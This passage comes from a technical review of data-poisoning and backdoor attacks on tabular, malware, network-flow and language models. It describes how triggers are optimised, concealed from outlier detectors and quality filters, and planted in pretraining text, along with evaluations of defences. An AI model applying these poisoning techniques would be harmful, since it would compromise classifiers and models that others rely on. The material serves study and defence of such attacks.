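A row can also be invalid even when the value in each column is valid. The forest data record soil type as 40 yes/no columns, and Tajalli and colleagues count each as a categorical feature. They describe no step that would prevent a poisoned plot from having two soil types or none. They say a good measure of how noticeable a trigger is should consider relationships between columns, but they leave this to future work.

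### How well CatBack worked

Two of the five datasets Tajalli and colleagues used, HIGGS and a set of credit-card transactions, have no categorical columns, so the evidence on categories comes from the forest data, a census table used to predict income, and a table of bank customers. The victim trained TabNet, SAINT, FT-Transformer or XGBoost. XGBoost doesn't provide the gradients the attack needs, so the attacker computed the perturbation on TabNet and relied on it to transfer to XGBoost.

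With 2% poison, the attack success rate was at least 99.8% on the forest data and between 88% and 100% on the other two tables. More poison usually raised the success rate, but in one census test with SAINT it fell from 93% to 79% when the poison rate rose from 2% to 5%. Accuracy on clean rows was usually within about one percentage point of the clean model's, although TabNet lost 3.5 points in one of the forest tests.

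All the attacks in the comparison below used a 2% poisoning rate. Tajalli and colleagues adapted BadNets, an attack from image research, by putting random valid values into about 8% of the columns.

| Dataset | Attack | FT-Transformer | SAINT | TabNet | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | Tabdoor | 15.2% | 17.5% | 2.0% | 18.6% |
| Census | BadNets | 86.8% | 87.8% | 53.0% | 100.0% |
| Census | CatBack | 99.6% | 93.4% | 97.1% | 99.5% |
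| Bank | Tabdoor | 28.8% | 78.1% | 24.2% | 99.3% |
| Bank | BadNets | 96.0% | 95.9% | 73.0% | 99.7% |
| Bank | CatBack | 99.9% | 100.0% | 88.2% | 97.3% |

On the other three datasets, all the attacks succeeded more than 93% of the time.

CatBack beat Tabdoor by a large margin, but this is only limited evidence that changing categorical columns helps. Tajalli and colleagues compared CatBack only with the version of Tabdoor that uses the most common values, because they considered out-of-range values too easy to spot. In some columns, most rows already have the most common value. Most people in the census data have no capital gains, for example, so setting that column to 0 would barely alter the table. This may be why Tabdoor did so badly there. Random values did much better, and on XGBoost they slightly outperformed CatBack. BadNets and Tabdoor changed only numerical columns, while CatBack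 could change every column and also optimised its values. On tables with both kinds of column, CatBack was never tested changing only categories or only numbers, so the contribution of the categorical columns is unknown.

### When the victim chooses a different encoding

The poisoned file contains ordinary categories, so the attacker does not need to know how the victim will encode the table. The conversion requires the category counts, and the attacker must keep the lookup table to apply the trigger to new rows.

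In the main experiments, the victim used scikit-learn's ordinal codes, so the victim's encoding always differed from the attacker's, and the attack still worked. Tajalli and colleagues mention one-hot encoding and embeddings as alternatives, but report no separate attack results for them. They compare their frequency-based encoding with one-hot and ordinal encoding only on clean-data accuracy. SAINT and FT-Transformer normally give each category a learned embedding, so the tests on these models may have covered embeddings as well, though the paper does not say so explicitly.

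The attack will probably work with one-hot encoding, because all these encodings keep different categories distinct, so none of them removes the trigger. The choice of encoding may still affect how much poisoned data a model needs to learn the trigger.

Tajalli and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from a test on Google's Vertex AI. They uploaded poisoned tables to its AutoML service, which prepares the data and chooses a model automatically. The attack succeeded between 97% and 100% of the time on all five datasets, and the service gave no warning. Google does not publish all the details of this pipeline, so the result doesn't show which encodings the attack can survive.

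How much of the data the attacker had mattered more on the small tables. When the attacker had only 10% of the rows, the success rate was still 88% to 95% on the census data but fell to between 52% and 83% on the bank data. Success rates on the three larger datasets hardly changed.

### Defences for tables

Outlier removal worked poorly against CatBack. Isolation Forest, a standard method that looks for rows that are easy to separate from the rest, flagged 520 census rows, but none of them were among the table's 520 poisoned rows. A random selection of the same size would have caught about ten. The poisoned rows were apparently more typical than genuine ones, as the penalty on uncommon values should make them. DBSCAN, which looks for rows outside dense clusters, found 94 of the poisoned rows but also flagged 14,204 clean ones, more than half of all rows.

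Other defences examine the trained model. Spectral Signatures records the model's internal activations for each training row, finds the direction in which they vary most, and removes the rows furthest along it. It separated most of Tabdoor's poison from the clean rows, but mostly failed when Pleiter and colleagues changed the trigger to the most common values within the target class. Against CatBack, it failed in more than three-quarters of cases, even though the defender knew the poison rate, but it found most of the poison in the bank data.

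Neural Cleanse searches for a small change that would send all inputs to one class. It didn't detect CatBack in any test, but this is weak evidence that the attack is well hidden. Pleiter and colleagues point out that the method doesn't work with only two classes, and four of the five datasets have two. But it also failed on the fifth, the forest data, which have seven. Beatrix, which compares correlations between activations, missed the attack as well.

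Fine-Pruning deletes neurons that clean data rarely activate and then trains the model a little more. Tajalli and colleagues conclude that it is generally ineffective, but their results depend heavily on the model. With FT-Transformer, Fine-Pruning reduced CatBack's success rate to about 25% on the census data, 23% on the bank data and almost zero on the credit-card data. With SAINT, the success rate remained above 65% on every dataset.

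Retraining on changed data also had mixed effects. Tajalli and colleagues altered a quarter of the columns in all test rows and a quarter of the training rows. The changes included replacing categories with the rarest one. After retraining, CatBack's success rate with TabNet fell to 19% on the census data and 24% on the forest data, but with SAINT it stayed above 91%.

### Records made entirely of codes

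Each payment in a customer's card history has a merchant category code, a standard number for the type of business. *Hiding Backdoors within Event Sequence Data via Poisoning Attacks* (Ermilova, Kovtun and colleagues, 2024) studies models that read only the sequence of these codes. Every code on the list is a valid input, so an attacker can add a payment to the sequence without computing fractional values.

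The experiments used three datasets of bank customers' payments. The models had to predict whether a customer would leave the bank, which of two age groups they belonged to, or whether they were married. These tasks are difficult, and the clean models were right only 55% to 64% of the time. Each model gave every code a learned embedding of 128 numbers. In the basic attack, the attacker appends a rare code to 10% of the training sequences and reverses their labels, using a different code for each class.

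The attack usually needed only one or two rare codes, compared with three or four codes of medium frequency or four or five popular ones. Embeddings probably explain part of the difference. Clean data contain few examples of a rare code, so the poison largely determines the embedding the model learns for it. A popular code has many clean examples that counteract the poison.

The attack was less reliable than those on tables. In some runs the backdoor did not work at all, especially with a transformer on the customer-loss data. The position of the codes mattered on the age data, where an LSTM (a network that reads a sequence one item at a time) learned the backdoor only when the codes were at the very end, but any position worked on the customer-loss data. The age sequences have 836 payments on average, compared with 97 for customer loss, so the LSTM may have failed to retain codes that came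 much earlier.

Whether a trigger survives preprocessing could also depend on its position. Ermilova and colleagues shorten long sequences by keeping only the most recent payments, which would remove a trigger near the start but leave one at the end. They did not test this effect separately.

They claim in their abstract that data cleaning and routine model checks are easy to carry out and prevent poisoning, but their experiments do not test data cleaning. Counting codes might well expose the basic attack, since two previously rare codes would each appear at the end of about one in twenty training sequences. But the attacker could use popular codes or a lower poison rate. Outlier detection also failed against CatBack, which is a reason not to assume that cleaning works in general.

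The paper tests one kind of model check, in which a bank compares a new model's predictions on clean data with those of a trusted model. After ordinary poisoning with a two-code trigger, the two models agreed on 62% of customers in the customer-loss data, 75% in the age data and 87% in the marriage data. Such differences might alert a bank, but Ermilova and colleagues do not report how often two separately trained clean models agree. Clean models might also disagree often on tasks this difficult, so a bank needs that figure to tell how much disagreement is suspicious.

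Two stronger versions of the attack are designed to pass the check. One starts from the clean model and changes only the embeddings of two rare codes, so predictions for customers without those codes stay the same. On the marriage data, the poisoned model gave the attacker's answer for 82% to 86% of triggered sequences, but this version was unreliable on the other two datasets. The second version adds a detector that switches to a separate, poisoned part of the model when it recognises the trigger. On triggered sequences, that part gave the attacker's answer at least 95% of the time on average. Agreement with the clean model rose to 81% on the customer-loss data but fell slightly, to 71%, on the age data.

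Both versions require control over training or the model's design, which an attacker who only supplies payment records does not have. They contradict the claim that a routine comparison prevents backdoors when a bank buys a finished model, but the claim remains untested when a bank trains its own model on poisoned records.

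## From a feature vector back to a working file

Adding a payment to a card history gives another valid card history, and the attackers on SpamBayes could turn any list of words into an email. Programs are harder to construct, because a program's feature vector may record its size, the permissions it requests and the text inside it, and the attacker must find a working program that matches all of these values at once.

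Turning an altered feature vector back into a working file is the inverse feature-mapping problem, which Biggio and colleagues left to future work. The edited program must still do its job, so many features can change in only one direction. Adding a permission to an app rarely does harm, for example, but removing one that the app uses can break it. Some features also depend on others, so an edit often changes features that the attacker did not choose. Adding a writable section to a Windows program, for instance, raises both the number of writable sections and the total number of sections.

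### One permission, two features

Suppose an Android malware detector uses four yes/no features: whether an app requests camera access, whether it requests any permission that Android classes as dangerous, whether it requests internet access, and whether it contains a web address.

An attacker working only with vectors has planted a backdoor whose trigger is the first feature. To hide a malicious app with the vector (0, 0, 1, 1), the attacker wants to change it to (1, 0, 1, 1). No app has that vector, because Android classes the camera permission as dangerous, so adding the permission switches on the first two features and gives (1, 1, 1, 1).

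Suppose the poisoned detector gives the first feature a weight of −3 and the second a weight of +2, and flags any app that scores above 0. The malicious app originally scored 2.5. The computed vector scores −0.5 and would pass, but the real app scores 1.5, so the detector still flags it. Now suppose another malicious app also scores 2.5 but already asks for the user's location, which is a dangerous permission too. Adding the camera permission to that app changes only the first feature, so it scores −0.5 and passes.

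Side effects do not always hurt a poisoning attack. If the attacker submits real harmless apps that ask for the camera, the camera feature and the dangerous-permissions feature appear together under a harmless label, so training may lower either weight. However, malware in the clean training data that asks for dangerous permissions will tend to keep the dangerous-permissions weight high.

### When a real object exists

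Pierazzi and colleagues, who study attacks on models that have already been trained, treat this problem formally. If $z$ is the original object, $T$ is a series of edits and $\varphi$ is the encoding, then

$$\varphi(T(z))=\varphi(z)+\delta+\eta.$$

Here $\delta$ is the change the attacker wants, and $\eta$ contains the side effects of keeping the object valid. In the camera example, $\delta=(1,0,0,0)$ and $\eta=(0,1,0,0)$ for the first app, while $\eta$ is zero for the second. Attackers generally cannot calculate $\eta$ for software in advance, because the same piece of code can have different side effects in different programs.

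An attack with a real object is possible only if some permitted change $\delta$ to its feature vector would fool the classifier. If the attacker can also produce every permitted $\delta$ exactly, the attack is guaranteed to be possible. An attacker who can set each pixel of an image independently can do this, but one who edits software usually cannot, and must search among the available edits. In a poisoning attack, the first condition is harder to check because the classifier does not exist yet, but producing a particular vector is no harder or easier than in an attack on an existing classifier.

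Pierazzi and colleagues also showed that an attacker can succeed despite side effects. They disguised Android malware by adding code from harmless apps, and chose each piece of code by considering all the features it would switch on. Some pieces supplied a feature typical of harmless apps but made the app look more malicious overall, because of the other code they depended on.

Every malicious app that the tool could edit without an error evaded both Drebin, a linear SVM with binary features, and a hardened version of Drebin that forces attackers to change more features. The extra changes did little to make the apps harder to edit, so the number of changed features was a poor measure of the attacker's effort.

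### Backdoors in malware classifiers

Security companies often train malware classifiers on files that anyone can submit to shared feeds and that antivirus engines then label. Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, designed a clean-label backdoor for this situation. The attacker adds a trigger to harmless programs and submits them, so the classifier learns to treat the trigger as a sign of harmless software. The attacker then releases malware with the same trigger.

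They chose the trigger with SHAP, a method that explains a model's output by dividing it among the features. A positive SHAP score means the feature pushed the model towards "malware", and a negative score means it pushed towards "harmless". Adding up the sizes of these scores over many files shows which features affect the model's output most.

One version of the attack sets the most important features to rare values. As with rare payment codes, few clean examples contradict such a trigger, but the poisoned files are easier to find because they are unusual.

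A stealthier version builds the trigger from values that already occur together. It picks a feature and value typical of harmless files, discards every file without that value, and chooses the next feature from the files that remain. Hundreds or thousands of real programs can share a trigger of up to 32 features chosen this way. The values are therefore consistent with one another, but it may still be impossible to add them to a particular program.

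The main experiments used EMBER, a dataset with 600,000 labelled Windows programs for training, half of them malicious. Each program has 2,351 features. Severi and colleagues attacked LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, and a neural network called EmberNN. They measured how much triggered malware the poisoned model still detected, counting only malware the clean model had detected.

At first, the attacker could change any feature. With 6,000 poisoned files (1% of the training set), an 8-feature trigger reduced LightGBM's detection rate from 100% to less than 3%. With 0.25% poison, the rate fell to 31%. EmberNN was more resistant and usually required a larger trigger. Accuracy on clean files hardly changed for either model.

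### From 2,351 features to 17

Severi and colleagues then built a tool to put triggers into actual programs, but it could handle only 17 features. Most EMBER features come from hashing, which assigns each item, such as a piece of text in the program, to one of a fixed number of counters. Working backwards from a desired set of counts to suitable text is very hard. Dropping the hashed features left 35, and removing those that depended on several others left 17.

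The table compares detection rates for triggered malware at 1% poison. The unrestricted attacks used 16 features.

| Trigger values | LightGBM, any feature | LightGBM, 17 editable features | EmberNN, any feature | EmberNN, 17 editable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare values | 0.2% | 59.4% | 33.5% | 41.0% |
| Values found together in harmless files | 0.1% | 83.2% | 11.1% | 84.6% |

The restriction greatly weakened the attack on LightGBM, and the stealthier triggers became much less effective on both models. Clean files that share the triggers' common values probably weaken the attack more when the attacker cannot use the most informative features.

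They describe the overall loss from the restriction as slight, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. However, the restricted results come from their tests of defences and may not be typical. In another test on LightGBM, an attacker limited to the 17 features and to querying the model reduced detection to 44.6% on average. They considered this attack slightly weaker than one with direct access to the model. They report that increasing the poison to 2% made the restricted attack on LightGBM about as effective as the unrestricted one at 1%.

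An attacker who knows less can still reduce detection. When Severi and colleagues computed the restricted trigger on a different model from the victim's, detection fell to 55% for LightGBM and 57% for EmberNN. When the attacker also had only 20% of the training data and used the stealthier kind of trigger, LightGBM's detection fell by about 11 percentage points at a 1% poisoning rate and 40 points at 4%.

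The attack also worked on other kinds of file. On a collection of 10,000 PDFs, a 1.5% poisoning rate reduced detection of triggered malware to 21% on average. The editing tool had bugs, so Severi and colleagues used only the files it had changed correctly and re-extracted each file's features after editing to account for side effects.

On the Drebin data, which have more than 545,000 yes/no features, the attack only added permissions and hardware requirements. With 2% poison, detection fell to 43%. But this trigger might not survive preprocessing. Pierazzi and colleagues criticise an earlier evasion attack that used the same editing method, because a defender can detect and remove permissions that an app requests but never uses.

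### Whether the files still run and keep their labels

A poisoned program must keep its harmless label, and the malware released later must still work. Severi and colleagues tested both requirements on 100 harmless and 100 malicious programs, using one trigger designed for LightGBM and another for EmberNN. They ran the edited programs for up to two minutes in a sandbox, an isolated environment that records what a program does.

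The tool failed to edit some programs, in more than 90% of cases because the program was already larger than the file size specified by the trigger. Every harmless program it edited kept its harmless label. Only 61% to 66% of the edited malware still behaved maliciously, although the sandbox had also missed 7 of the 100 original malicious programs. Overall, up to 75% of the harmless programs and 47% of the malicious ones were usable.

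Those success rates are probably high enough for an attacker, who needs only a small share of the available programs and can write new ones to suit the trigger. But they come from a small sample and a two-minute run, which could miss malware that still works and might not show whether malware that did something suspicious had lost other functions.

The evidence on labels is also limited. Besides using the sandbox, Severi and colleagues scanned the edited files with two antivirus products, ESET and Norton, and no harmless program's label changed. Training sets can combine results from many more engines. EMBER, for example, counts a program as malicious only if at least 40 engines flag it. Pierazzi and colleagues accept an app as harmless only if no engine flags it, and discard any app that one to three engines flag. Under that rule, a single false alarm would remove a poisoned file.

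Such a false alarm is plausible because antivirus companies often flag programs merely for hiding or compressing their code. A poisoned file need not do either, but this practice shows that an engine can flag a file for how it is built as well as for what it does.

Human vetting could catch files that automatic labelling misses, but it is expensive. In *On the Robustness of Machine Learning Training in Security Sensitive Environments*, a thesis that covers this work and later research, Severi (2024) notes that companies can pay crowds of workers to check images or text but need expert analysts to check programs.

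### Finding the poison after training

Severi and colleagues tested three defences on the 32 features most important to the model. The defender in these tests had a small amount of trusted data and knew that the attacker would target important features.

Isolation Forest, the outlier method that failed against CatBack, found all 6,000 poisoned files when the trigger used rare values. It also removed between 11,000 and 15,000 of the roughly 300,000 harmless files, and detection of triggered malware returned to more than 99%. But when it used all the features instead of the selected 32, it found only about 1% of the poisoned files.

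Isolation Forest failed against triggers made of values that occur together in harmless files. It removed 204 of the 6,000 poisoned files in the LightGBM test and 175 in the EmberNN test, roughly as many as a random selection of the same size would have caught, or fewer. However, detection stayed at 83% to 85% with these triggers. With 17 editable features and 1% poison, the attacker therefore had to choose between a fairly effective trigger that a well-prepared defender could remove and a stealthy one that usually failed.

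The other defences discarded more clean data. A clustering method removed between a quarter and two-thirds of the poison, but also more than 93,000 harmless files in every test. Spectral Signatures removed about 45,000 harmless files and never found more than a sixth of the poison. Even so, it raised EmberNN's detection of malware with the stealthier trigger from 85% to 97%, so a defence may not have to find all the poison.

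A defender can also examine the finished model. *Jigsaw Puzzle* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tested a detector called MNTD on the stealthiest version of the 2020 attack. MNTD trains a classifier on many clean and deliberately backdoored models to tell the two apart. It scored 0.919 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Yang and colleagues suspected that the backdoor was easy to detect because it protected any malware that contained the trigger. Malware authors have little reason to protect one another, so the team designed a selective backdoor for Android. It is meant to work only when the trigger appears with characteristics shared by the attacker's own malware, so other authors' malware should remain detectable even if it contains the trigger.

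For a vector $x$ of yes/no features, the trigger is a list $m$ of zeros and ones that gives

$$x^*=(1-m)\odot x+m,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. A 1 in $m$ switches the corresponding feature on, and a 0 leaves it unchanged. The attacker looks for a small trigger that makes the poisoned model accept the attacker's own malware but not other malware. That model depends on the trigger, so the method alternates between improving the trigger and updating an approximation of the poisoned model.

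The dataset contained 134,759 harmless apps and 14,775 malicious ones from 400 families. Yang and colleagues report that the backdoor protected the chosen malware, had much less effect on other malware, and evaded MNTD and three other defences. They also built triggers from harmless apps' code. The side effects of that code made the backdoor slightly easier to detect, but it still evaded MNTD.

### Poisoning network connection logs

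Network monitoring adds another complication because one feature vector can summarise many separate events. In *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers*, Severi, Boboila and colleagues (2023) attacked classifiers that use logs from Zeek, a tool that records each connection's port, protocol, duration and volume of data. The classifier receives only totals, counts, minimums and maximums for groups of connections made within 30 seconds that share an internal computer and destination port.

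The attacker can insert connections but cannot change or remove existing ones, so counts, totals and maximums can only rise and minimums can only fall. The fields also depend on each other, since particular protocols use particular ports and more packets usually carry more bytes.

As in the malware attack, Severi and colleagues identified the features that mattered most and chose values that additional traffic could produce. They then looked for a recorded sequence of connections that came close to those values. An unbroken sequence preserves the order and timing of related connections.

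In the main experiment, the attacker wanted a classifier to label botnet traffic as normal. A botnet is a network of infected computers under one person's control. The poison rate is the share of feature vectors, not connections, that contain the trigger. At a poison rate of 0.1%, a classifier based on decision trees classified up to 70% of triggered malicious examples as normal, and at 1% this rose to about 95%. The attack was less effective against a neural network, where the full trigger succeeded about 70% of the time.

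The attacker did not need access to the victim's classifier. Measuring feature importance with a decision tree trained on the attacker's own data worked at least as well, on average, as querying the victim's model for SHAP scores.

The attack was much less effective when the victim trained the classifier on the compressed output of an auto-encoder, a neural network that learns to compress data and reconstruct it. The attack succeeded 7% of the time at 1% poison, 36% at 4% and 63% at 10%. An auto-encoder trains without labels, so it may not preserve the details that make the trigger effective. But the test also replaced the 30-second windows with blocks of 100 connections, so the auto-encoder may not explain the whole difference. The trigger took up 50 connections, and shorter triggers did not work well.

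Isolation Forest was ineffective here too, even though the defender trained it on clean data. Its F1 score, which combines the share of poison found with the share of alarms that are correct, never exceeded 0.02 out of 1. Severi's thesis proposes a defence for both network logs and malware. The defence groups similar training examples using selected features, then scores the groups repeatedly to isolate suspicious ones.

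Severi and colleagues also used a statistical model of normal traffic to generate triggers. These needed fewer connections than recorded triggers, resembled normal traffic more closely and succeeded more than 70% of the time against the neural network. However, some generated connections might be impossible under TCP, which requires the steps of a connection to follow a set order. Recorded connections avoid this problem because they have already happened, but Zeek may log them differently if related connections fall into different time windows.

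The attack also depends on the poisoned traffic keeping its normal label. The experiments add triggers recorded from malicious traffic to normal traffic and leave the label unchanged. If the operator's labelling method recognised the added connections as botnet activity, it would label the poisoned examples malicious, and the classifier would learn to detect the trigger.

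## Tokenised text

An attacker who has computed a list of tokens can turn it into text by looking up each token and joining the pieces, which is far easier than building a working program from a feature vector. But the victim's software may clean the text before splitting it into tokens again, and the model may then train on a different list from the one the attacker computed.

### From a sentence to embeddings

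Most language models read pieces of words, often chosen by byte-pair encoding (BPE). *Broken-Token* (2025) explains that BPE repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring units in a large sample of text. Frequent words become single tokens, while rare words stay in several parts.

A BPE tokeniser might split "The film was unfunny." into six tokens: "The", " film", " was", " un", "funny" and ".". The space belongs to the token after it, so "film" at the start of a text is a different token from " film" in the middle of a sentence. The model looks up each token's learned embedding, which usually contains hundreds or thousands of numbers. Unlike a bag-of-words vector, the resulting sequence preserves word order.

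Because the model computes with embeddings, an attacker can calculate a gradient for every position in a poisoned text. But a vocabulary typically contains only tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, so the valid embeddings are isolated points in a high-dimensional space.

### Why the nearest token can cancel a step

Suppose each embedding has two numbers and the attacker wants to replace the token "slow", at (0, 0), in a poisoned sentence. The gradient points to the right, and each unit of movement in that direction should add 1 unit of damage. Vertical movement should make no difference. The attacker takes a step of length 1 along the gradient and arrives at (1, 0).

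| Token | Embedding | Predicted gain | Distance from (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| slow | (0, 0) | 0 | 1.0 |
| brief | (−1, 1) | −1 | 2.2 |
| long | (4, 1) | +4 | 3.2 |

No token has the embedding (1, 0), and the nearest one is "slow" again. Rounding to it undoes the step, so the next step will start from the same token with the same gradient. The only helpful replacement, "long", is the furthest away.

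A longer step can fix this. If the attacker moves a distance $s$ in the direction $d$ from the current embedding $e$, the nearest token is the one whose embedding $e'$ has the highest value of

$$d\cdot(e'-e)-\frac{\lVert e'-e\rVert^2}{2s}.$$

The first part is the gain that the gradient predicts, and the second is a penalty for distance. The current token always scores 0. With $s=1$, "long" scores $4-8.5=-4.5$ and loses to "slow", but it wins once the step is longer than about 2.1. As $s$ grows, the penalty shrinks towards zero, leaving only the predicted gain. An attacker can therefore skip the step and rank all the tokens by predicted gain. The prediction is less reliable for distant tokens, though, as it was for whole flips of yes/no features.

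### Splitting the text a second time

Even a list of valid tokens may change before it reaches the model. Suppose the attacker's search picks " sun" followed by "light". If the vocabulary contains " sunlight" as a single token, the tokeniser will probably use that instead. The model then trains on the embedding of " sunlight", which the attacker never considered, rather than the two embeddings the attacker chose.

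Decoding a token sequence to text and encoding it again can produce different tokens, so that $\text{encode}(\text{decode}(x))\neq x$. Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) report in *Winter Soldier* that this happens quite often. They wanted a model to respond to a prompt made of random tokens, so they converted the prompt to text and back and used the resulting tokens. One round trip is enough if the tokeniser doesn't alter the text, because the new tokens spell the same text and a second round trip would return them unchanged. An attacker who corrects a poisoned text this way should measure its effect again, since the corrected tokens are not the ones the search selected.

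Some pipelines also normalise text before splitting it, for example by converting it to lower case, replacing unusual characters with standard ones or reducing several spaces to one. If a trigger differs from ordinary text only in its capital letters, lower-casing gives the poisoned and clean inputs identical tokens. The poisoned examples are then just ordinary examples with wrong labels, which may reduce the model's accuracy but can't create a backdoor. *All You Need is "Love"* (2018), which is about hate-speech detectors, discusses removing every space from both the training and the test data for character-level models. This extreme form of normalisation would also remove any trigger made of unusual spacing.

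Even without normalisation, a tokeniser can map different unusual characters to the same "unknown" token. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) describes how look-alike and invisible characters can turn a word into this token or split it into the wrong pieces. An attacker who poisons data with such characters has the same problem as one who invents a category in a table, because any other unknown character might also activate the backdoor. Byte-level tokenisers avoid this because they can represent any character.

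Unusual token splits are better known as a way to mislead a finished model. *TokenBreak* (Schulz, Yeung and Evans, 2025) manipulates how text splits into tokens to get it past a trained classifier. This is an evasion attack, which relies on splits that may confuse the model because they are unfamiliar. A poisoning attacker instead puts the unfamiliar tokens into the training set so that the model learns what the attacker wants them to mean.

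### Ranking replacements by gradient

Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, used the ranking method to plant backdoors triggered by ordinary phrases, such as the name of a product. A user who mentions the product activates the backdoor without knowing it. To prevent defenders from finding the poisoned examples by searching the training data for the phrase, they required that no poisoned example share a token with the trigger.

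Their method starts from a sentence that does contain the trigger and replaces one token at a time until none of the trigger's tokens are left. To judge a replacement, the attacker needs to know how training on the sentence would change the model. Full retraining would take too long, so the attacker calculates a single training step,

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_t} L_{\text{train}}(\mathcal D_c\cup\mathcal D_p;\theta_t),$$

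where $\eta$ is the length of the step. The attacker's loss $L_{\text{adv}}$ is low when the updated model gives the wrong answer the attacker wants on sentences containing the trigger. The gradient of $L_{\text{adv}}$ with respect to the embedding at position $i$ then ranks every token in the vocabulary by

$$e'^{\top}\,\nabla_{e_i}L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_{t+1}),$$

with the lowest values first. This is the same ranking as in the two-dimensional example, with the sign reversed because the attacker wants a lower loss. As in Xiao and colleagues' search through yes/no features, the ranking only supplies a shortlist. The attacker tries the best 50 candidates, at the cost of one training step each instead of a complete retraining, and keeps the one that gives the lowest loss.

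The attacker doesn't know the victim's parameters, so Wallace and colleagues averaged the gradient over several clean models trained from different random starting points and stopped at different times. They tested the poison on newly trained models on three tasks.

| Task | Clean training examples | Poisoned examples | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment: negative sentences labelled positive | 67,439 | 50 | 49% for one trigger |
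| Dialogue: negative comments about a product | about 50,000 | 150 | nearly 20% |
| German–English translation: a chosen mistranslation | 160,239 | up to 150, with repeats | over 40% |

In the sentiment test, the poison made up less than 0.1% of the examples, and accuracy on ordinary sentences fell by no more than 0.1 percentage points. The translation test slightly relaxed the rule against shared words by allowing the poison to include one word of the phrase.

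The search made the poison harder to find but much less effective than plain sentences containing the trigger. Fifty of these plain sentences gave a 100% success rate for all three sentiment triggers. For translation, more than 30 plain examples were enough to reach 100%.

The concealed sentences were often ungrammatical, so Wallace and colleagues tested whether a defender could find them by their perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. After sorting 6,970 sentences from highest to lowest perplexity, a defender would find 18 of the 50 poisoned ones in the first 622, compared with four or five in a random selection of that size. The poison was less conspicuous because the film reviews also include many odd sentences.

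Stopping training early also weakened the attack but reduced accuracy. A defender who already knew the trigger could do better by looking for training examples with internal representations close to those of the misclassified sentences, but still had to inspect 1,555 examples to find 42 of the 50 poisoned ones.

### Optimising probabilities and sampling text

An attacker can let each position hold a mixture of tokens instead of swapping tokens one by one. Bouaziz and colleagues did this in *Winter Soldier*, which poisons a language model during pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, when the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Their stated purpose is defensive, to let the owner of a text collection hide poison in it and later check whether somebody else's model trained on the collection.

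The owner picks a secret prompt and a secret response, both made of random tokens, and wants the model to give the response after the prompt. Neither appears in the training data. The poison consists of other texts, chosen so that training on them shifts the model's parameters in the same direction as training on the secret would. For a secret prompt $x_s$, a secret response $y_s$ and a poisoned text $x_p$, the attacker tries to maximise

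$$\cos\bigl(\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y_s\mid x_s),\;\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_p)\bigr).$$

The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Witches' Brew uses the same idea for images, and Wu and colleagues' alignment score uses it for tables.

To make the problem continuous, the attacker gives every position in $x_p$ a probability for each token in the vocabulary. At each position, the model receives the average of the token embeddings, weighted by these probabilities. In the two-dimensional example, a position that is half "brief" and half "long" has the embedding (1.5, 1), which matches no token but still has a gradient. The attacker adjusts the probabilities by following that gradient, then draws one token for each position and converts the result to text.

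This is relaxation followed by randomised rounding, with one choice per position as for a categorical column. The rounding preserves the average embedding, but a language model does not respond linearly to embeddings, so the average effect may still change. Bouaziz and colleagues reduce the gap between the relaxed and rounded text with the Gumbel-Softmax method, which adds random noise to the scores behind the probabilities and tends to give most of the weight to one token. The optimisation therefore works with mixtures that are fairly close to single tokens.

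They trained models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters from scratch, all small by current standards. The two smaller models trained on 5 billion tokens and the largest on 10 billion. The conference version of *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues, 2026) describes an updated set-up with 64 poisoned texts of 256 tokens for each secret. The main test used four secrets and poisoned 0.003% of the training tokens. For the 360-million-parameter model, that comes to about 150,000 tokens, or nearly 600 texts. Only 256 of these were different, so a pipeline that deletes duplicates would remove more than half of them.

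### How to read the success figures

Bouaziz and colleagues do not require the model to give the secret response outright. They check whether each secret token is among the model's $\ell$ most probable predictions, with $\ell$ up to 20, and calculate how unlikely the result would be without poisoning. A random token from a vocabulary of $V=49{,}136$ is in the top $\ell$ with probability $\ell/V$. With four one-token secrets, the chance of at least $k$ hits is roughly

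$$\binom{4}{k}\left(\frac{\ell}{V}\right)^{k}.$$

These probabilities (p-values) become tiny after very few hits. The 2025 version reports p-values as low as $10^{-14}$ for the 360-million-parameter model. The formula gives about that value when three of the four secret tokens are the model's first choice, or when all four are in its top 20.

The same calculation helps with the tests of transfer between models, in which the attacker computed the poison on one size of model and the victim trained another. For a victim with 135 million parameters and $\ell=10$, the results were:

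| Model used to compute the poison | Reported p-value | Hits that this implies |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million parameters | $8.13\times10^{-4}$ | 1 of 4 |
| 360 million | $2.48\times10^{-7}$ | 2 of 4 |
| 1.4 billion | $3.37\times10^{-11}$ | 3 of 4 |

Bouaziz and colleagues conclude that poison from larger models works better on smaller ones. The evidence for this is weak, because the best and worst cases differ by only two secret tokens, even though their p-values differ by a factor of more than 10 million. The evidence that poison can transfer between model sizes at all is stronger, because even two hits would be very unlikely by chance.

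The largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, gave the clearest result. With four secrets of five tokens each, the p-value was $1.09\times10^{-55}$, roughly what the formula gives if 17 of the 20 secret tokens are in the top 20. This model had trained on twice as many tokens as the others, so its size may not be the only reason it learned the secrets better. The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks.

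For a dataset owner, such numbers are strong evidence that somebody used the data. They are weaker evidence of what an attacker could achieve, because the test supplies the correct earlier tokens of the response before checking the next one, and a token can count as a hit even when the model ranks 19 others above it. As Bouaziz and colleagues expected, placing the secret in the training data was more effective than using the computed poison. An attacker would use the computed poison only to keep the secret out of the data.

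### The filter test

Bouaziz and colleagues also checked whether a defender could find the poison with a quality classifier from NVIDIA's NeMo Curator, a toolkit for preparing training text. The classifier rated every poisoned text as low quality. This isn't surprising, since the method does nothing to make the text readable, and the sample they print is a jumble of unrelated words and fragments.

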